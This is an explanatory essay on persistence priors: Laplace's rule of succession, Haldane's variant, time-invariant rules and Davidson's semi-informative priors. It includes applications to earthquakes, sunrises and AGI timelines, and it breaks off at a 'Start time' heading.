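# Laplace's rule, the Lindy effect and the Copernican delta-t argument as reasons to expect things to last, and where they fail

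## What a persistence prior is and the tools needed to judge one

A persistence prior is a starting probability that a state will continue, or that an event will stay absent, based mainly on how long it has done so. Forecasters commonly calculate it with Laplace's rule of succession, the Lindy effect or J. Richard Gott's delta-t argument, but people also reason this way without mathematics. *The Lindy Effect*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2023), begins by asking which of two books will go out of print first if we know only that one has been in print for three years and the other for three hundred. The natural answer is the younger book, because three centuries of readers are some evidence that people will keep wanting the older one, while the younger may turn out to be a fashion.

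The same question has opposite answers for a three-year-old and a ninety-year-old, because their ages support opposite conclusions about remaining life. For some things, age is no evidence about remaining life. Telling these cases apart takes a little probability theory.

### Continuing states and absent events

Some persistence priors concern a continuing state, such as a wall standing, a firm trading or a species surviving. Others concern an event that has not happened, such as a large earthquake striking a town, human extinction, or the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Formally, the two kinds differ only in wording ("the wall stands" and "the wall has not fallen" describe the same fact), so the same formulas apply to both.

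In practice absent events are harder, partly because of the start time, the moment from which the forecaster counts the record. The absence of AGI has no clear starting date, as a wall does, so a forecaster could count from the first humans, the first computers or the founding of AI as a research field. The choice greatly affects the length of the record, and therefore the forecast. Counting from the first humans looks absurd, since nobody in the Bronze Age could have built AGI and its absence then doesn't show how hard it is to build now.

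The other difficulty is finding comparable cases. Many walls, firms and species no longer exist, so a forecaster can look up how long similar ones lasted. Insurers likewise price a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a set of cases a reference class. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses the insurance example to argue that human extinction through AI has no reference class, because it would be unlike any other event. It also concedes that this is a matter of degree, since no reference class is ever clearly the correct one. An earthquake in a town with no recorded earthquakes is an intermediate case, because other towns on similar faults have recorded them.

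A forecaster with a good reference class has little need of a persistence prior. Forecasters are most tempted to rely on the length of the record alone when they have no other evidence, as is the case for most events that have never happened.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian reasoning is the standard way to turn a record into a forecast. The forecaster starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior. She then works out each hypothesis's likelihood, which is how probable the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. She multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence.

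Suppose half of all new books are durable, with a 90% chance of staying in print through any given year, and the other half are fashions, with a 50% chance. A forecaster cannot tell which kind a new book is, so her prior for "durable" is 50%. Three years later the book is still in print. A durable book had a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 chance of lasting that long, and a fashion had a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 chance. The priors are equal, so they cancel, and the posterior for "durable" is 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125), or about 85%.

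The forecast changes with it. On the day of publication, the book had a 70% chance of lasting one more year, the average of 90% and 50%. After three years the chance is 84%, though the book itself has not improved. Ord makes the same point about a radioactive isotope with an unknown half-life. As time passes without a decay, the observer has reason to expect a longer wait, even though the atom has not changed.

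Confidence in the example also has a ceiling. After ten years the posterior for "durable" is 99.7% and the chance of another year is just under 90%. That chance can never exceed 90%, because the forecaster assumed at the outset that no book does better. On her assumptions, a 300-year-old book is no safer than a 30-year-old one. A long record can keep raising confidence only if the prior gives some probability to things that almost never end. Ord shows that this holds well beyond toy examples. If a forecaster is certain that the risk exceeds some fixed minimum, however small, the benefit of age eventually fades.

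A persistence prior already uses one piece of evidence, the thing's age. It is "prior" only to whatever else the forecaster might learn, such as a book's sales figures or its publisher's debts, and she should expect to revise it when she learns them.

### Survival functions and hazard rates

Two functions describe how long things last. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that something lasts beyond a given time t. For a durable book in the example, S(3) is 0.729. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that the thing ends now, given that it has lasted until now. If f(t) is the probability density of lifetimes that end at exactly t, then

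h(t) = f(t) / S(t).

Dividing by S(t) makes the hazard rate measure risk only among those who have survived to t. Very few people die at the age of 110, so f(110) is tiny, but that is because very few people reach 110. Those who do have a high risk of dying, so the hazard rate at 110 is high.

Either function determines the other. Survival falls exponentially with the total hazard that has accumulated so far:

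S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

A forecaster usually wants the chance that something of age T lasts a further time t, which is S(T + t) / S(T).

Unlike a probability, a hazard rate can exceed one. At a constant hazard of 0.69 a year, the chance of surviving the year is e^(−0.69), or about 50%. A small annual hazard is nearly equal to the chance of ending within the year. For example, a hazard of 0.05 a year gives a 4.9% chance.

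Whether a thing's expected remaining life rises, falls or stays the same as it gets older depends on how its hazard changes. *Gini-Type Index for Ageing/Rejuvenating Populations* (2014) calls a population "ageing" if its hazard rises with time and "rejuvenating" if its hazard falls. Human adults are ageing in this sense, and their hazard rises roughly exponentially in late life. Frogs are rejuvenating for much of their lives. They produce many young and protect few of them, so most die early, and a frog that survives this period has better prospects than it did as a tadpole. A drinking glass in a café has a nearly constant hazard, because it hardly wears out and breaks when somebody drops it, which is about as likely this week as last.

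The table below uses three invented hazards, with t in years, to show how far apart these patterns drift.

| Hazard per year | Chance of one more year at age 1 | At age 10 | At age 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Rising: 0.01 × t | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| Falling: 0.5 / √t | 66% | 86% | 93% |

The three things look much alike at age ten, so a forecaster who knew only that each had lasted ten years could not tell them apart. Mistaking one for another would lead to a large forecasting error by age fifty.

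### Why a constant, known hazard makes age irrelevant

If the hazard is a constant k, the survival function is S(t) = e^(−kt), the exponential distribution. It is the only continuous lifetime distribution with a constant hazard. The chance that something of age T lasts a further time t is then

e^(−k(T + t)) / e^(−kT) = e^(−kt).

The age T has cancelled. Mathematicians call this property memorylessness, and a radioactive atom of a known isotope is the textbook case.

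If the forecaster knew that every book faced a hazard of 0.05 a year, the younger book's chance of lasting another ten years would be S(13) / S(3), or 0.522 / 0.861, which is 61%. For the older book, S(310) and S(300) are both tiny, but their ratio is also 61%, so its three-hundred-year record doesn't improve its chance.

Something close to this happens in extreme old age. *Human mortality at extreme age* (2020) finds that above the age of 108 the hazard levels off at about 0.69 a year (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.77), which means about one chance in two of surviving each further year. A person who has just turned 108 has about one chance in 32 of reaching 113, but anyone who does reach 113 still has about one chance in two of reaching 114. The level of the plateau may differ between groups. The study's figures for 94 French men imply only about one chance in three of surviving a further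 year, compared with one in two for French women.

All of this assumes that the forecaster knows the hazard. With a hazard of 0.05 a year, a new book has about three chances in ten million of lasting three centuries. Someone who finds a three-hundred-year-old book in a shop therefore has more reason to doubt the 0.05 than to credit luck. Once she doubts it, the book's age is informative again because, as in the earlier update, it raises the probability that the book is durable rather than a fashion.

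Actuaries have data on millions of deaths and a very good idea of how the human hazard changes with age. Ord points out that one more person's survival to a given age adds only a single data point to what a life table already contains, so it barely shifts the estimate. A persistence prior is therefore most useful when the forecaster doesn't know the hazard but has some reason to think it is not rising fast. When she has a life table or can see signs of deterioration, she should use that evidence instead.

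### Three arguments for expecting persistence

The three arguments all try to get a forecast out of a record when the hazard is unknown.

Laplace's rule of succession, from the early nineteenth century, treats each past period as a draw from an urn of unknown contents. After n draws without a failure, it gives the next draw a 1/(n + 2) chance of failing. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have more life left, and in its strict form the median remaining life equals the present age. The delta-t argument, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993, treats the present as a random moment in a thing's life, so there is an even chance that at least half of that life lies ahead.

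The arguments have much the same practical implications for the two books. Each book has roughly even odds of doubling its age, which means another three years in print for one and another three hundred for the other. If the books' fates are independent, extending these odds to other durations makes it about 96% likely that the younger goes out of print first.

That answer is precise but uses very little information, and the same reasoning easily goes wrong. It gives a bridge that opened last month an even chance of closing within the next month, which is far too pessimistic given how long bridges usually stand. It also gives a century-old bridge an even chance of lasting another century regardless of the condition of its steel, which is too optimistic if the steel is corroding.

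### Why the question matters for AI

Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, but forecasters disagree about how well that record predicts its future once machines may become more capable than people. In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptical group put the chance that AI causes human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 0.12%, and the concerned group put it at 20%. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. To the sceptics, the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill a species that has survived so long, while to the concerned group it was that the species will carry on alongside something smarter than itself. Concerned participants thought that AI would change the world too much for past frequencies to be a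 helpful guide. They also had in mind the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

A single panel of experts can also give different forecasts for a familiar future and an unfamiliar one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

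## Laplace's rule of succession and the assumptions behind it

In the new book example, the forecaster considered only two possible chances of the book staying in print. Laplace's rule of succession comes from the same kind of updating, but she considers every chance from 0 to 1. She can use the rule without knowing anything about books, walls or earthquakes, which explains both its appeal and most of the objections to it.

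### Deriving the rule

Laplace's rule applies to a series of trials that each end in success or failure. In a persistence prior, a success is a trial in which nothing ends, such as a year in which the wall stays standing or no earthquake occurs. Every trial has the same chance of success, p, and given p, the trials are independent. The forecaster does not know p and regards all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior.

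She then observes n successes and no failures. If the chance of success is p, the likelihood of that record is pⁿ. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives pⁿ again, and the area under that curve is

∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

She divides by this area so that the total comes to one, which makes the posterior density (n + 1)pⁿ. To forecast the next trial, she averages p over the posterior:

∫₀¹ p × (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

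After one success the chance of another is 2/3, after ten it is 11/12, and after a hundred it is 101/102. After n successes and no failures, the chance of failure on the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) gives the general form of the rule for a mixed record. After r successes in n trials, the chance of another success is (r + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the frequency of successes. When the real record contains no failures, the forecaster gives failure a chance above zero only because of the imaginary one.

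### From the next trial to a long run

Forecasters usually care about more than the next trial. For m further successes in a row, the forecaster averages pᵐ instead of p:

∫₀¹ pᵐ × (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

She could also multiply the single-trial forecasts together, since the product (n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × ... cancels to the same fraction. If m is n + 1, the answer is exactly 1/2, so a run of ten successes has an even chance of lasting eleven more, and a run of a thousand has an even chance of lasting 1,001 more. For large numbers the formula is very close to n/(n + m), which is the T/(T + t) formula from the other two arguments.

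A forecaster who uses the rule can thus be very confident about tomorrow and still expect the run to end. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes the Victorian logician Augustus De Morgan, who considered 100 instances that all agree, with 1,000 still to examine. The odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest agreeing. The chance of unbroken success over an endless future is zero, however long the record.

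In 1918 the English philosopher C. D. Broad obtained the same results without any infinite series. His urn holds N balls, and every possible number of black balls, from 0 to N, is equally likely beforehand. If n balls are drawn without replacement and all are black, the chance that the next is black is (n + 1)/(n + 2), whatever the size of the urn, and the chance that all N are black is (n + 1)/(N + 1). Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier had found the first result in 1799, as Zabell points out. The finite version replaces the unknown chance p with the proportion of black balls, which is more tangible. It also makes a weakness easier to see, since someone who has seen 100 of the world's 10,000 ravens, all of them black, would have to put the chance that every raven is black at about 1%.

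### The sunrise problem

The best-known application of the rule is to tomorrow's sunrise, an example older than the rule. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume remarked that anyone who called the sunrise "only probable" would appear ridiculous, although experience is our only assurance of it. His *Enquiry* of 1748 proposed a separate class of "proofs" for arguments from experience that leave no room for doubt. Thomas Bayes was working on his theorem at about this time. Zabell cites an entry in Bayes's notebook, written between 1746 and 1749, that proves one of its rules, and suggests that Hume's challenge prompted the work.

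Bayes died in 1761, and his friend Richard Price published the theorem three years later. In an appendix to Bayes's essay, Price imagined a person newly arrived in the world, who watches the sun go down and has no idea whether it will come back. One return gives odds of 3 to 1 that the sun's chance of rising is better than even, and a million returns give odds of about 2^1,000,000 to 1. After one return, the posterior density of that chance, p, is 2p, and three-quarters of the area under it lies above p = 1/2. These odds are easy to confuse with the odds on the next sunrise, which Laplace's rule puts at only 2 to 1 after one return.

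Price warned that his figures "suppose a previous total ignorance of nature". People who have lived in the world for a while know that nature is generally regular, so one or two observations of something new may justify a much stronger expectation than the calculation gives.

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902), Laplace took history to go back five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the odds on another sunrise were 1,826,214 to one. Zabell thinks this brought Laplace more ridicule than anything else he wrote. The odds are for someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far. In the next sentence, which critics tend to leave out, Laplace says that the number is "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons and sees that nothing can now interrupt it.

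Even so, the calculation gives far too low a probability that the sun will keep rising over longer periods. Keynes reports in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that a German professor named Bobek applied the same principles to the next 4,000 years and found that the sun's chance of rising every day was no more than about two-thirds. Zabell recalculates it as 56%.

De Morgan defended the rule by saying that its probabilities are "merely minima", which other knowledge can raise. That is true of the sunrise, but other knowledge can also lower them. John Norton, a philosopher of science, suggests applying the rule to people waking up in the morning, and works out the true chances from US mortality tables. A 20-year-old man has about one chance in 311,000 of not waking tomorrow. Laplace's rule, applied to his twenty years of waking up, gives about one in 7,300, which is over forty times too high.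 For a 100-year-old woman the true risk is about one in 1,000, but the rule gives one in 36,500. The rule understates her risk because it doesn't account for how that risk has risen over decades as she aged.

### The principle of indifference

The uniform prior depends on the principle of indifference. Under this principle, a forecaster should give several alternatives equal probabilities if she knows no reason to favour any of them. Keynes coined the name and then set out the contradictions the principle leads to.

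One problem with the principle of indifference involves a book of unknown colour. If we have no evidence about whether the book is red or not red, we assign each possibility a chance of 1/2. The same reasoning gives black a chance of 1/2 and blue a chance of 1/2, which is impossible, because the book can be only one colour and the three chances add up to more than 1. Listing every colour separately would avoid this contradiction, but there is no single correct list of colours.

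Keynes took a more troublesome example from the German philosopher Johannes von Kries. Suppose we know only that a substance's specific volume (its volume per unit of mass) lies between 1 and 3. Indifference makes it as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 3. But we could equally well describe the substance by its density, which is one divided by the specific volume and so lies between 1/3 and 1. Indifference about density makes the density as likely to lie below 2/3 as above it, so the specific volume is now as likely to lie below 1.5 as above it, though our evidence has not changed.

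The same thing happens with risk. A forecaster who treats every chance of failure per trial as equally likely gives even odds that the chance is above 1/2, which would mean the thing lasts fewer than two trials on average. She would be unlikely to give those odds if someone asked her how long she expected such things to last.

A small example from Laplace's own book shows where the arbitrariness comes in. An urn holds two balls, each either white or black. Somebody draws a white ball, puts it back and draws white again. Laplace treated "one of each colour" and "both white" as equally likely beforehand, and found that the next draw has a 9/10 chance of being white. But if each ball was independently as likely to be white as black, one of each colour was twice as likely beforehand as two whites, because it can happen in two ways, and the chance is 5/6.

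In 1854 the mathematician George Boole took this much further by imagining an urn with infinitely many balls and treating every possible assignment of colours to them as equally likely. Nearly all such assignments are about half white, so the next draw has a 1/2 chance of being white even after a million white balls in a row. Laplace had instead treated every proportion of white balls as equally likely. The principle of indifference gives no grounds for choosing between the two assumptions, but only a forecaster who picks Laplace's will learn from past draws.

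The statistician Karl Pearson tried to defend the uniform prior as a fact of experience, arguing that the frequencies statisticians meet in practice do not cluster around any particular value. Keynes replied that they obviously do. Someone investigating what share of a population has red hair, or is called Jones, should not think it as likely to be above 50% as below, because the share is near zero for most positive characteristics.

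The uniform assumption is even less plausible for an event that requires a combination of conditions. Suppose an event needs two independent conditions, and a forecaster gives the chance of each a uniform prior. The chance of the event then cannot also have a uniform prior, and there is an 85% probability that it is below 1/2. Many of the events people worry about need several things to go wrong, so a uniform prior on their chance per trial will often exaggerate the danger.

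These objections matter less when the record is mixed, because the evidence then soon outweighs the prior. The logician W. E. Johnson showed in 1932 that a forecaster could replace Laplace's single imaginary success and failure with any positive number k of each. If 60 trials include 20 failures, the chance that the next trial fails is 33.9% if k is 1 and 33.4% if k is 0.1. If the 60 trials include no failures, however, the chance is 1.6% if k is 1 and only 0.17% if k is 0.1. Further successes lower both figures, but the first remains about ten times the second.

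### Exchangeability

The derivation also requires trials to resemble repeated draws from the same urn. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, an early supporter of Laplace, argued that we expect the sun to rise for the same kind of reason that we expect not to draw the one black ball among ten million white ones. A century later the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand objected that the chance of drawing the black ball is a fact about the urn, while the probability of a sunrise varies from person to person.

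Laplace noted that if we changed the coin before every toss, earlier tosses would be no guide to later ones. His point leaves open how a forecaster can tell whether years or sunrises are enough like tosses of a single coin for the rule to apply.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave the most exact answer. He asked only whether the forecaster thinks the order of the outcomes matters. If she gives "success, success, failure" the same probability as "success, failure, success" and "failure, success, success", and does likewise for series of every length, the outcomes are exchangeable for her. In 1931 he proved that if an endless series of successes and failures is exchangeable, the frequency of success is certain to settle down to some limit θ, and the probability of k successes in n trials is

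∫₀¹ C(n, k) θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ),

where C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k successes can occur and μ is the forecaster's probability distribution for θ. This is the formula for a coin with an unknown bias. A forecaster who thinks that order is irrelevant must therefore reason as if each trial had the same unknown chance of success, whether or not she believes that such a chance exists in nature.

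De Finetti's theorem justifies the coin but not the uniform prior, since μ can be any distribution. He also worked out what the rule of succession becomes when μ is unrestricted. For a record of n successes and no failures, the chance of another success is

(n + 1)/(n + 1 + R).

R is the probability the forecaster gave, before the first trial, to exactly one failure in n + 1 trials, divided by the probability she gave to none. Under a uniform prior, every number of failures is equally likely, so R is 1, which gives Laplace's rule. If she thought one failure much less likely than none, R is close to zero and the next trial is less likely to fail than Laplace's rule implies. R is large if she thought one failure much more likely than none, and the next trial is then more likely to fail than the rule implies.

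Exchangeability often fails. A corroding bridge is more likely to collapse in its hundredth year than in its tenth, so the order of outcomes matters. Sunrises are not exchangeable either, for a different reason that Norton emphasises. The sun is sure to rise unless there is a cosmic catastrophe, and after one it would not rise again, so "rise, rise, fail" is a conceivable sequence but "fail, rise, rise" is not. The same is true of extinction and anything else that can happen only once.

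The forecast of the first failure is the same whether or not failure is permanent. To find the chance of another success after n successes, the forecaster divides the probability of n + 1 successes in a row by the probability of n in a row, and neither depends on what would happen after a failure. She can therefore treat p as the chance of getting through one more day without a catastrophe. She still needs stationarity, meaning that this chance must be the same today as it was throughout the record, which is not true of the corroding bridge.

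### Norton's objection

Norton thinks it is a mistake to look for a general rule of this kind. According to his material theory of induction, facts about a particular subject license inferences from past cases to future ones, and no formal rule does so for every subject. He accepts the mathematics of Laplace's rule but finds hardly any real problem to which it applies. He allows that it applies when someone picks a coin at random from an urn of coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, then gets heads on every toss. The rule works in this case because the uniform prior is a true description of the urn.

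Forecasting the sunrise requires other facts, such as how the earth rotates and how many stray bodies might collide with it. Norton holds that if we know only that something has succeeded n times, and not what it is, we cannot say whether it will succeed again. He thinks that people who give a probability anyway have invented its precision. Someone who adopts a uniform prior, which may look neutral, is 99% sure before seeing any evidence that the chance of success is below 0.99.

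Norton shows that we can't learn from a record of trials if we consider every possible prior at once, though doing so might seem more honest than choosing one. For any record and any probability we pick, some prior gives the next trial that probability, so even after a million trials we would still know nothing about the next one.

The best Bayesian reply comes from de Finetti's work. Exchangeability is a judgement about one particular series, not a default rule, and forecasters need facts specific to that series to make it well. If a forecaster makes that judgement and has not ruled out any long-run frequency in advance, then to be consistent she must expect future frequencies to resemble past ones. Zabell regards this as a real solution to Hume's problem, though a qualitative one, since it gives no unique number and reasonable people may differ. Forecasters also can't always decline to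 answer. An insurer who covers a new type of satellite must set a premium, and any premium implies something about the probability of a claim.

Norton objects that once we let subjective opinion into the calculation through the prior, it is very hard to remove. This seems too pessimistic for a record that contains both successes and failures, as Johnson's formula shows, but his case is much stronger for an unbroken record. The Bayesian reply gives the forecaster good reason to expect failures to be rare. To judge whether the chance of a failure is 1/(n + 2), a tenth of that or ten times as much, she also needs the kind of facts Norton has in mind.

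### Haldane's rule and whether the event can happen at all

Laplace's uniform prior gives zero probability to each individual value of p, including p = 1, at which failure is impossible. This assumption matters especially for events that have never happened. Zabell notes that it is the opposite of an open mind. A forecaster with this prior is certain from the start that failures will eventually occur, and no amount of evidence can change that.

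Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate the problem using the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked about 2 × 10¹⁸ cases without finding an exception, but under a uniform prior, the probability that no exception exists is still zero.

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys suggested in 1919 that the prior should reserve some probability for the extremes. In 1932 J. B. S. Haldane turned the idea into a specific rule. Its simplest form gives a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that failure is impossible and 1/2 to the hypothesis that failure is possible, with a uniform prior over its chance.

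If failure is impossible, a record of n successes was certain to occur. If it is possible, the record had a likelihood of 1/(n + 1), the area calculated earlier. Each favourable case therefore adds to the evidence for impossibility, and after n of them its posterior probability is

1 / (1 + 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

In Laplace's rule, this fraction is the probability that the next trial will succeed, but here it is the probability that failure will never happen. The chance of a failure on the next trial is the 1/(n + 2) probability that failure is possible, multiplied by the 1/(n + 2) chance that it then occurs, or 1/(n + 2)². After ten favourable cases, that is one in 144, compared with one in 12 under Laplace's rule.

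Over longer runs the difference is larger. After ten favourable cases, the probability that failure is impossible is 11/12, in which case eleven more successes are certain. The probability that failure is possible is 1/12, in which case eleven more successes have the even chance given by Laplace's rule. The total probability of eleven more successes is therefore 11/12 + 1/24, or 23/24. With Laplace's prior, a forecaster would need a record of 252 successes instead of ten to be as confident about the next eleven cases.

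The table gives the forecasts of five people who have seen the same ten favourable cases and differ only in their priors.

| Prior | Chance that the next case is favourable | Chance that the next 11 all are |
|---|---|---|
| Boole's: every arrangement equally likely | 50% | 0.05% |
| Laplace's: every chance equally likely | 91.7% | 50% |
| 1% that failure is impossible, otherwise Laplace's | 92.5% | 55% |
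| 10% that failure is impossible, otherwise Laplace's | 96.3% | 78% |
| Haldane's: 50% that failure is impossible, otherwise Laplace's | 99.3% | 95.8% |

Haldane's prior is no more neutral than Laplace's. Applied to a town that has gone ten years without an earthquake, it gives a 92% chance that no earthquake could ever strike there. If the town lies on an active fault, that is dangerously wrong, because earthquakes in similar places have shown that one is possible. For a perpetual motion machine, the prior of 1/2 on impossibility is instead far too low, because physics gives such strong reasons to think nobody can build one that the number of failed attempts hardly matters.

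For an event that has never happened, it may be more useful to ask whether it can happen than to count how long it has not happened. A forecaster who begins with Haldane's prior and sees ten favourable cases gives a 96% probability that the next eleven will all be favourable. If she then reads a convincing demonstration that failure is possible, and it tells her nothing about how likely failure is, that probability falls to 50%. An eleventh favourable case would instead have raised it by less than one percentage point.

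Price did not count the newcomer's first sight of the sun as evidence of regularity, because it showed only that the sun could appear. Someone studying an event that has never happened has no such first appearance, so she has to find out whether the event is possible from similar cases elsewhere or from an understanding of how it would come about.

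## Counting years instead of trials, and the case of AGI not yet built

Each draw from Laplace's urn is a separate trial, but time doesn't come divided into trials. Someone who applies the rule to ten years without an earthquake has to choose whether to count one quiet decade, ten quiet years or 3,652 quiet days, and her forecast depends on that choice.

### One record, several answers

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate the problem with two seismologists in an invented region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. Local architects ask how likely the next ten years are to be quiet as well. The chief seismologist counts the past decade as one quiet trial, so the rule gives the next decade a 2/3 chance of being quiet. Her assistant counts it as ten quiet trials, one per year, so the rule gives the next ten years an 11/21 chance, or about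 52%, of all being quiet.

Dividing the decade into N trials would have given an answer of (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches 1/2 as N grows. Nothing about earthquakes favours one value of N over another.

The seismologists disagree because they started from different priors, although neither chose one deliberately. The chief treated every chance of an earthquake per decade as equally likely, which made a quiet decade 50% likely before she had looked at any data. Her assistant treated every chance per year as equally likely, which gave a quiet decade a prior probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × 10/11 = 1/11. Keynes's example of density and specific volume involves the same conflict between priors.

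| Length of a trial | Prior chance of a quiet decade | Chance of a second quiet decade after the first |
|---|---|---|
| Decade | 1/2 | 66.7% |
| Year | 1/11 | 52.4% |
| Month | 1/121 | 50.2% |
| Day | 1/3,653 | 50.0% |

Ten years of data bring the forecasts much closer together than the priors were. The choice of unit matters more when the record is shorter. After a single quiet year, counting yearly trials gives a 17% chance of ten more quiet years, while counting monthly trials gives 10%.

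### A rule that does not depend on the unit

Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to drop trials. They assume that events follow a Poisson process, arriving in continuous time at a constant but unknown rate λ. As with any constant hazard, the chance of no events during a time t is e^(−λt).

The forecaster now needs a prior for λ, and it should not depend on whether she measures time in years or decades. Changing the unit multiplies every rate by some constant c. If f(λ) is the prior density, it stays the same only if

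c × f(cλ) = f(λ) for every positive c,

and this requires f(λ) to be proportional to 1/λ. The result is a scale-invariant prior. It gives rates between one a century and one a decade the same weight as rates between one a decade and one a year, and likewise for every other tenfold band. There are infinitely many such bands in both directions, so the total weight is infinite and the prior is improper.

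Suppose the forecaster then observes S events during a time T. The likelihood is proportional to λ^S × e^(−λT), and multiplying by the prior reduces the power of λ by one. To find the chance of no events during a further time t, she averages e^(−λt) over the posterior:

∫₀^∞ λ^(S−1) e^(−λ(T + t)) dλ / ∫₀^∞ λ^(S−1) e^(−λT) dλ = (1 + t/T)^(−S).

The unit has disappeared, because the answer depends only on the ratio of t to T.

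In 2022, Sevilla and Erdil used the new rule to estimate the chance of another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before 2030. The three most recent had struck in 2010, 2014 and 2015. They started the record at the 2010 earthquake. A record that starts at an event is bound to contain it, so that event is not evidence about the rate, and they set S to 2. With about 12 years of record and 7.5 years to go, the new rule gives a 62% chance, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. They then went back to 1906 and used fourteen earthquakes, which is enough data that the choice of prior has little effect. The new rule gave 55.6%, and Laplace's rule, this time with yearly trials, gave 60.5%.

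### What happens when there are no events

Persistence priors mostly concern events that have not happened, and the new rule fails for these. If S is zero, the probability of no event in a further time t, (1 + t/T)^(−S), equals 1 for every t. A forecaster who watched for one afternoon without an earthquake would be certain that none would ever come. An eventless record counts against high rates but barely affects rates close to zero, to which the prior gives infinite weight, so the posterior is still not a proper probability distribution.

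Sevilla and Erdil fix the rule by adding to the record one imaginary event, which they call a virtual success. After a time T with no events, the chance of none during a further time t is then T/(T + t).

They reach the same formula in two other ways. One applies Laplace's rule to shorter and shorter trials and takes the limit. The other uses a simple version of Solomonoff induction, a method that favours hypotheses a short computer program can express. They consider only programs that print some number of zeros and then ones forever, giving less weight to programs with longer runs of zeros. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because all these derivations assume that the event will eventually happen. If a program that prints only zeros is also allowed, it becomes more probable the longer the event fails to occur, much as in Haldane's rule.

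The imaginary event also makes rare events look more likely. It multiplies the prior by λ, which cancels the 1/λ and leaves every rate equally likely, so rates between one a decade and one a year have ten times the weight of rates between one a century and one a decade. The earlier table shows the same bias. As the trials get shorter, the prior chance of a decade without the event falls towards zero, so the T/(T + t) formula suits a forecaster who was almost certain at the outset that the event would come very soon.

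Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short, or when the forecast period is much longer than the record. In those cases they recommend choosing a prior from background information instead.

### A fifty-fifty chance on the first trial

Tom Davidson had proposed a way to do that a year earlier in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on when people might build AGI. He argues that Laplace's rule usually gives unprecedented events too high a probability because of where it starts. On the first trial, n is zero and the formula 1/(n + 2) gives the event a chance of 1/2.

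That is absurd for most events people worry about. In 1950, when two countries had nuclear weapons, a forecaster using Laplace's rule with each year as a trial would have put the chance of nuclear war that year at 50%. She would also have given the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, a 50% chance of collapsing within its first year. After nineteen years without a collapse, she would still put the chance for the next year at one in 21, and nobody would work in a building with that risk. The rule ignores everything engineers knew about the tower before it opened, so only those nineteen years bring the estimate down from 50%.

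The same problem arises with AI research. Most people date the field to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and Laplace's rule with yearly trials would have given its founders a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Two-year trials would have reduced the ten-year figure to 83%, and monthly trials would have raised it to 99%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly, and a forecaster in 1956 could have known this.

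### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson's remedy keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. He counts the creation of AGI as a success and each year without it as a failure, which reverses how the terms were used for Laplace's rule above.

The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, which Laplace's rule sets at 1/2. The number of virtual successes determines how fast the forecaster lowers her estimate as failures accumulate. The start time is when she begins counting, and the trial definition is what she counts as one trial.

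If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case in which N is 2 and v is 1. If v is 1 but N is free to vary, the chance that the next m trials all fail is

(N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m).

This is the T/(T + t) formula with N − 1 extra trials added to the record. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore has the same effect as 299 years of observed failure before research began. Someone who gave the Gherkin one chance in 10,000 of collapsing in its first year would put the annual chance at one in 10,019 after it had stood for nineteen years, so the record would barely change her estimate.

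This approach also largely solves the time-unit problem. A forecaster who thinks a project has a 10% chance of succeeding within twenty years can choose a first-trial probability to match, whether she counts in months or years. Shorter trials are more numerous, but each is less likely to succeed, and the two effects cancel.

#### Virtual successes

The surer a forecaster is of her first-trial probability, the more virtual successes she uses. If she starts at 1/100, fifty failures lower the chance of success on the next trial to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/150 with one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson thinks the drop to 1/600 is too large, because someone who expected a 1% chance a year should not be very surprised by fifty years of failure. He thinks the drop to 1/105 is too small unless she knows of many similar projects. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. When trials are calendar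 years, the choice within that range has little effect on his forecasts.

#### Start time

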